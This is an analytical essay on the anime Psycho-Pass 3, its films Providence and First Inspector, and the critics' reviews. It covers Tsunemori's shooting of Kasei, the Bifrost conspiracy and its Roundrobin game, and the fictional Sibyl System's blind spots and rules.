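Tsunemori suspects the prison from the start, but she can't go there. Sibyl knows she might someday decide it is beyond saving, and if she suddenly left Tokyo, it might think she had gone rogue. Shimotsuki can go because her faith in Sibyl makes her less of a threat, but that faith also limits her criticism. She can object when Sibyl falls short of its purpose, as it did at Sanctuary, but she accepts locking people up when their Crime Coefficient reaches 100 and shooting them when it reaches 300. Tsunemori objects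 to the principle but has to live with it because she sees no better alternative.

The trouble with Eisenbeis's argument is that Sibyl decides whether to listen to Tsunemori. It can dismiss or imprison her, and by Psycho-Pass 3 it is planning to replace her with a new Inspector, Arata Shindo. Her strongest leverage is what she knows, but she believes using it could bring society down, and Sibyl knows she believes this. She therefore relies mostly on Sibyl's wish to improve. That gives her some influence, but Sibyl can grant her requests without giving up much. In the 2015 film, it let her have a free election, and its android won. She can advise Sibyl but cannot bind it as a court can bind a ruler.

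### What Tsunemori did in Providence

Psycho-Pass 3 began in 2019 with Tsunemori already in custody. Anime News Network's article *Psycho-Pass 3*, written after two episodes, could report little more than that she had done something criminal in public and that her allies supported it. The explanation came in 2023 with Psycho-Pass Providence, which Shiotani directed from a script by Fukami and Ubukata.

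The film starts in January 2118, with Tsunemori opposing a plan to dissolve the Ministry of Justice. The Peacebreakers, a rogue government black-ops unit, murder a scientist for her research on the Conflict Coefficient, which Sibyl could use to control warfare and foreign relations. Implants keep their Crime Coefficients low while they kill. They also cause the death of Joji Saiga, Tsunemori's mentor. Then Kasei closes the investigation, because Sibyl has promised the Peacebreakers the research and their own island state if they support its expansion overseas. Tsunemori raids the island anyway, and Sibyl responds by promoting her to a senior post in the Ministry of Welfare. She publicly shoots Kasei at her inauguration, and her Crime Coefficient stays low.

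In *Psycho-Pass Providence*, a scathing review for Anime News Network, Kennedy finds it ridiculous that Tsunemori only now starts to question Sibyl seriously, and can't see why this case should push her to it. She has known what Sibyl is for about five years, so it is late, but she had been arguing with it all that time, and a bargain with the people responsible for her mentor's death seems reason enough to stop arguing. Kennedy also found the film dull and hard to follow, and suspected from a vague interview with Shiotani that nobody making it knew what they wanted it to say. Other reviewers were kinder. The Guardian gave it three stars out of five and called it thought-provoking, if overcrowded with officials.

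Before the shooting, Tsunemori writes to Kogami that she intends to challenge Sibyl's control of justice. If a reading is the only test of guilt, she is innocent even after shooting the head of the Public Safety Bureau in front of a roomful of witnesses, and the police have no grounds to arrest her. Hardly anyone in the room would accept that. To hold her, the state needs a law that forbids the act itself, however calm the person who commits it. Her arrest is therefore an argument for keeping the law, and with it the ministry that Sibyl no longer thought necessary. When she leaves prison at the end of First Inspector, she returns to the police under Shimotsuki as what Psycho-Pass Wiki calls a "statutory Enforcer", which suggests that the law, rather than her reading, made her an Enforcer.

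The demonstration is flawed because Tsunemori knows that Kasei is an artificial body Sibyl can replace, which may be partly why her reading stays clear. The audience thinks it has watched a murder. If she had told them what Kasei was, the shooting would have looked more like sabotage and proved less about the law, so even here she keeps Sibyl's secret. Sibyl still puts its expansion on hold, which is more than Tsunemori achieved as an Inspector, when she could not even keep the investigation open.

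## Psycho-Pass 3: how Bifrost profits from what Sibyl cannot see

Psycho-Pass 3 is set in 2120, when Japan is taking in immigrants from the war-torn world outside and many Japanese resent them. The eight episodes follow two new police Inspectors, Arata Shindo and Kei Mikhail Ignatov. Shindo can mentally reconstruct what another person did and felt, a talent the series calls Mental Trace. Ignatov is a Russian-born former soldier. Shindo's father killed Ignatov's brother and then himself. Eisenbeis, in *Psycho-Pass 3 Episode 3*, says the two friends trust each other absolutely because they share a hidden goal. They want to know what lay behind those deaths, and their cases keep leading them towards Bifrost, a secret organisation that makes money from crimes nobody seems to have committed.

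### How the game works

Bifrost has three ranks. The Congressmen at the top gamble against one another through Roundrobin, a program hidden beneath Nona Tower. Under them are numbered agents called Inspectors, like the police officers who hunt them. At the bottom are the Foxes, ordinary people who mostly don't know they are working for anybody. Going by the fan wiki's page *Bifrost*, a round of the game runs roughly like this:

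1. Roundrobin presents the Congressmen with a real case, such as a company in trouble or an election.
2. Each Congressman bets on how it will turn out, often by trading shares on inside knowledge.
3. A Congressman who wants to push the outcome one way calls on an Inspector.
4. The Inspector divides the job into small favours and finds Foxes to do them.
5. Roundrobin settles the bets. Its chairs can trap a Congressman who has lost or cheated, and it then disintegrates them.

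Bifrost often finds its Foxes through businesses such as online advice sites. It helps them with a problem and asks for a favour in return, and each favour looks like a slip or an accident if anyone notices it. Siddiqui adds that many Foxes are vulnerable immigrants. Some never learn that Bifrost exists. One Fox, Mao Kisaragi, is now an Enforcer in Shindo's unit. Koichi Azusawa, a Bifrost Inspector, had manipulated her into helping to cause a car crash that killed a police Inspector.

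The name comes from the Greek myth of the Teumessian fox, which nobody could catch. Bifrost's Inspectors carry a picture of the fox on their business cards. The first episode's title refers to Laelaps, a hound that always caught its prey, and the hound represents the police. In the myth, Zeus turns both animals to stone because the chase can have no result. This is another puzzle about absolute powers, like the one behind Kamui's challenge to Sibyl.

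Bifrost began as part of Sibyl. According to TV Tropes, Bifrost's founders were programmers who debugged the system in its early days with a program called Roundrobin. It gave Sibyl problems to solve so that Sibyl would improve, and its builders kept it separate from Sibyl's brains to prevent tampering. But this separation also let the debuggers hide the flaws they found, and they discovered that they could make money from them. As Sibyl improved, Roundrobin had more trouble finding problems in society. According to Siddiqui, the Congressmen then began to create problems so that they could keep winning.

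### The Hyper Transport affair

In the first episode, a transport drone carrying mostly immigrants crashes into a harbour, and one passenger, Rick Fellows, is missing. Shindo works out that Fellows was sucked out when the cargo ramp opened, and the body turns up in the water. Fellows worked for Hyper Transport and had data that incriminated two of its executives, Takumi Yonehara and Tetsuya Sasagawa. They were running an illegal subprime loan scheme, lending to people unlikely to be able to repay, and it did great damage to immigrants and the poor.

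Fellows was killed to keep the loans secret. Eisenbeis, in *Psycho-Pass 3 Episode 2*, counts seventeen people who each did one harmless thing that, combined with the others, killed Fellows. Even then, he would have lived if he had stayed where he was supposed to be. So none of the seventeen feels responsible, and anyone looking into the death could call it an accident or blame Fellows himself.

Meanwhile Shizuka Homura, a new Congressman, bets against the company by selling its shares short. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return, so he gains if the price falls. If Homura sold a thousand borrowed shares at 500 yen, for example, and bought them back at 100, he would make 400,000 yen before fees. He can do this without touching anyone, as long as he knows, or makes sure, that bad news is coming.

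An audit frightens Yonehara so much that his Psycho-Pass rises to a criminal level. He is dead by the time the police fight their way through a gang's territory to reach him. Sasagawa tries to leave the country, but a Ministry of Foreign Affairs team that now includes Kogami and Ginoza catches him. He is also Bifrost's Seventh Inspector, and the Congressmen accept his loss to keep Sibyl from tracing them. The sacrifice is clever because Sasagawa really is guilty, which makes the case look finished. He dies in a car accident three episodes later.

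Eisenbeis finds a second blind spot in the loans. The executives knew what they were doing, but they were so far removed from the people they ruined that their readings didn't change until they had to face the crime. Yonehara's reading rose because he feared getting caught. This blind spot is arguably worse for Sibyl than the murder, because any executive who never meets his customers could exploit it, while the murder took seventeen people and a careful planner.

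### Why nobody's Hue clouds

The scanners read the Foxes correctly, unlike Makishima, whose reading stayed clear whatever he did, and Kamui, who gave no reading at all. A Fox who leaves a door unlocked as a favour means no harm and feels no guilt, so a low Crime Coefficient correctly reflects their state of mind, and a better scanner would give the same result. Bifrost also doesn't need a rare kind of mind or a brilliant surgeon, since almost anyone will do a small favour for someone who has helped them.

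Its Inspectors are harder to explain, because they do intend harm. PiunikaWeb's *Spoilers Psycho Pass 3 First Inspector finally exposes Bifrost and Roundrobin* says that they keep their coefficients low by leaving the final result to chance. In the last episode Azusawa, who holds the rank of First Inspector, has a crane drop building materials on the car of Yayoi Kunizuka, a former Enforcer. He takes her press card, reports the accident himself and leaves her survival to chance. She lives. This would be a weak excuse in court, but a man who sincerely believes he only set the odds might well stay calm, and the scanners seem to respond largely to calm. The end of First Inspector supports this explanation, because Azusawa beats Shindo with his own hands in order to drive his coefficient up.

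Under Bifrost's method, seventeen people can unwittingly help to kill a man and keep clear Hues. Courts in many countries have long treated a person who uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime as the one who committed it. But a court has to work out who planned what, and Sibyl's Japan has no trials. In *Psycho-Pass 3 Episode 7*, Eisenbeis points out the reverse problem with Ignatov's wife, Maiko, who kills a cult leader after he takes her hostage. Without trials there is no such thing as justified self-defence, so the state detains her for treatment as a latent criminal.

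Siddiqui describes Bifrost's delegation as a way of diffusing culpability and accountability, and sees the organisation as a reflection of Sibyl. Both turn people into parts of a process they don't understand, and both move from predicting society to arranging it so that their predictions come true. The comparison is a good one, but his wider view that most of Sibyl's enemies stand for a politics of liberation doesn't fit Bifrost. Makishima wanted to bring Sibyl down and Kamui wanted to judge it, but the Congressmen need it to keep running because everyone's trust in a clear Hue keeps their crimes hidden.

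Two longer plots, about an election for governor of Tokyo and a special zone for religious freedom, add some variations. In the first, killers get past the scanners in suspended animation. The winning candidate, Karina Komiya, has secretly campaigned with an AI copy of herself called Ma-Karina, and Azusawa later reveals that Bifrost helped develop it as a new way to exploit Sibyl. In the second, Bifrost takes over a plan by reformers to expose corruption in the immigration system, and suicide bombers kill several people. The bombers had all received a Hue treatment from a cult led by the son of Kyoko Saionji, a Congressman. Roundrobin kills Saionji for interfering in the game illegally.

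Random Curiosity's *Agamemnon's Offering* suggests the religious zone would help new immigrants adapt in a way Sibyl approves of. In PiunikaWeb's more critical reading, Sibyl tolerated religion to cover up conflicts it couldn't process, and considered them solved as long as everyone's Hue looked healthy.

### The group score that never comes up

At the end of Psycho-Pass 2, Sibyl resolved to judge groups as well as individuals. Bifrost looks like the kind of group a collective Psycho-Pass was meant to judge. Kamui was an odd test case because he was one man made of many people, but the Foxes are decent people who do harm together. Ubukata led the writing of both series, so he almost certainly remembered the idea. Yet Psycho-Pass 3 never seems to explain why Sibyl doesn't use it.

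Judging the seventeen people in Fellows's case as a group probably wouldn't have saved him. They presumably all had clear readings, so the group's reading would also be clear, whether Sibyl used the average or the maximum.

Sibyl would also have to know whom to include in a group's score. This was clear for Kamui, whose parts shared a body, and for Sibyl, whose brains share a machine. But the Foxes may never have met, so a detective could list them only after working out how Fellows died, and by then the police would learn nothing new from the score.

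The Congressmen and their Inspectors are a better target, since they belong to one organisation and know what it does. But if their readings are also clear, the same calculation protects them. Sibyl would also have to find them, and they meet in a place it can't detect.

The most charitable explanation is that Sibyl accepted the collective Psycho-Pass in principle but hasn't yet learned to apply it widely. Psycho-Pass Providence, which came out later but takes place in 2118, gives this some support, because rating whole communities is still being researched in that film. Even so, a line of dialogue explaining this would have helped. In his review of the seventh episode, Eisenbeis counts the power to judge a society among the changes Tsunemori forced on Sibyl, but he doesn't ask why it is no use against Bifrost.

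### The bet that ends Bifrost

First Inspector begins where the series stops. Azusawa seizes the Public Safety Bureau's headquarters with a hacker and two mercenaries, arms the latent criminals in its cells and threatens to kill everyone inside unless Komiya resigns. The last two Congressmen bet on the result, Haruki Shirogane on Azusawa and Homura on the police. The bureau's new chief, another of Sibyl's artificial bodies, jumps off the building before Azusawa can use her as a hostage. TV Tropes says she does it so that nobody will find out what she is.

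The detectives use Ma-Karina to convince Azusawa that Komiya is dead. Ignatov, who has agreed to help Homura in return for his wife's release, secretly sends him Ma-Karina's data. Homura uses it to beat the AI that guides Shirogane's investments, and Shirogane loses the game and dies.

As the only Congressman left, Homura has to name a new opponent, and he chooses Sibyl. Roundrobin hides its games from Sibyl but opens them to registered players, so the nomination gives Sibyl access to everything. Sibyl thanks Roundrobin for doing the job it was built for, shuts it down and absorbs it. PiunikaWeb found Roundrobin's origin disappointing because Bifrost could have been Sibyl's nemesis but turned out to be an old part of it. But the origin explains how Bifrost knew Sibyl's weaknesses so well and why a single nomination could end Bifrost.

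According to TV Tropes, Homura had been working with Sibyl all along. That suggests another reason the collective Psycho-Pass never comes up, since Sibyl couldn't scan people it couldn't find and had to send someone in. It also reflects badly on Sibyl, which would have known about Bifrost while people were still dying in Bifrost's games and its own agent was betting on the results. Sibyl had tolerated deaths at Sanctuary too, though with Bifrost it could at least say it was trying to end them.

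Azusawa attacked the building to reach Sibyl's core, because he worships Sibyl and wants to join it. Shindo takes him there. Sibyl turns him down because he is not criminally asymptomatic, and calls him a "self-righteous game enthusiast". He had thought he was asymptomatic, but he only has a talent for keeping his reading low. The rejection restores the entry requirement from the first series, which Psycho-Pass 2 had muddled.

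Sibyl then breaks its own rules by altering Shindo's Dominator and ordering him to kill Azusawa. Shindo refuses. In Siddiqui's account, Shindo says that nobody may take away a person's right to atone, while Azusawa begs him to obey. Sibyl gives way. Azusawa attacks Shindo, hoping to raise his own coefficient past 300 and die, but Shindo paralyses him first. Siddiqui takes the scene to show that Sibyl still leaves its officers a little autonomy. Shindo's refusal goes further than Tsunemori's choice of whom to stun and when in her first case, because he makes Sibyl withdraw an order.

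The public hears none of this. Komiya announces that domestic terrorists opposed to Sibyl carried out the attack, which is close to the opposite of the truth. Homura, who unlike his predecessor is a real human, becomes chief of the bureau on condition that Sibyl frees Tsunemori. TV Tropes suggests that Sibyl means to reveal itself to the public soon, with Shindo as its go-between.

### Will Sibyl take Shindo's brain?

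Near the end of the series, Shimotsuki discovers that Shindo is criminally asymptomatic, and Sibyl tells Tsunemori that it plans to add him to its ranks. According to Eisenbeis, this sets Sibyl's official purpose, a mentally safe society for everyone, against its hidden one, collecting asymptomatic brains to perfect itself. The two hadn't clashed before because, as far as anyone knew, every asymptomatic person Sibyl had found was a criminal. Shindo obeys the law and believes in the system. Under its own rules, Sibyl must leave him alone, but its wish to improve gives it a reason to take his brain. Eisenbeis asks whether Sibyl is "ultimately selfless or selfish" and thinks Tsunemori means to make it answer.

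The film reveals that Shindo's father brought him to the core as a small boy and told him he might join Sibyl one day. Shindo chose an ordinary life. His father made a deal with Bifrost to hide him and had Shindo's memories of the visit sealed. At the end, Sibyl lets him remain an Inspector and doesn't take his brain.

Sibyl thus seems to have put its rules first, but it gives up little by doing so. Shindo alive is a loyal officer who can point out its faults, and his brain will still be there if he ever changes his mind. A real test would be if Sibyl had to take him at once or lose him for good. In the same room, it had just tampered with a Dominator to have a man killed and stopped only because Shindo objected. Eisenbeis's question remains open, although Sibyl looks better here than it did with Makishima, whom it hunted across Tokyo for his brain.

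### What critics thought

Most critics preferred Psycho-Pass 3 to Psycho-Pass 2. In *Psycho-Pass 3 Episode 1*, Eisenbeis says it has no trouble finding its own path through its predecessors' world. In his last review of the series, *Psycho-Pass 3 Episode 8*, he credits this to the range of social subjects it covers: a loan scandal, a plot against a pop star turned politician, a religion that worships Sibyl, and a homogeneous country's struggle with immigration, which he calls a crisis in real Japan too. He ranks the series with the best hard science fiction he has seen in a while.

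That made the last episode more disappointing for him, because it felt like the start of another arc and didn't explain what Bifrost is, what its leaders want or what Tsunemori had done. He concludes that the eight episodes are really about Ignatov, who is worn down by xenophobia and his wife's detention until he betrays his friends. This is a fair account of the character, but his story stands out partly because the series postpones its main plot. Anime News Network, which published his reviews, gave First Inspector an A for its themes and characters but warned that it makes little sense without the series. First Inspector answers several of his questions, but Tsunemori's crime wasn't explained until 2023.

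PiunikaWeb gave the film 8 out of 10 despite large gaps in the plot and a rather forced resolution. It also criticized Mental Trace as hocus-pocus in an otherwise rational world. That matters for Bifrost because the detectives need a near-magical talent to see what the scanners miss. Patient police work might have made a stronger case against relying on scans. The Japan Media Arts Festival's *PSYCHO-PASS 3 FIRST INSPECTOR* lists the film as one of the festival's jury selections.

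Comparisons with Urobuchi's series were mixed. The German site Ninotaku wrote after one episode that Shindo fitted in well beside Urobuchi's characters, especially Tsunemori. Anime Mikomi's community review of First Inspector (2021) praised the siege but found nearly everything else less compelling than the first season. It called Azusawa flat and criticized the film for explaining Bifrost's origins through exposition. Makishima could defend his view of human beings well enough for viewers to partly agree with him, whereas Azusawa wants to join Sibyl without understanding who can, and has no argument left once Sibyl corrects him.
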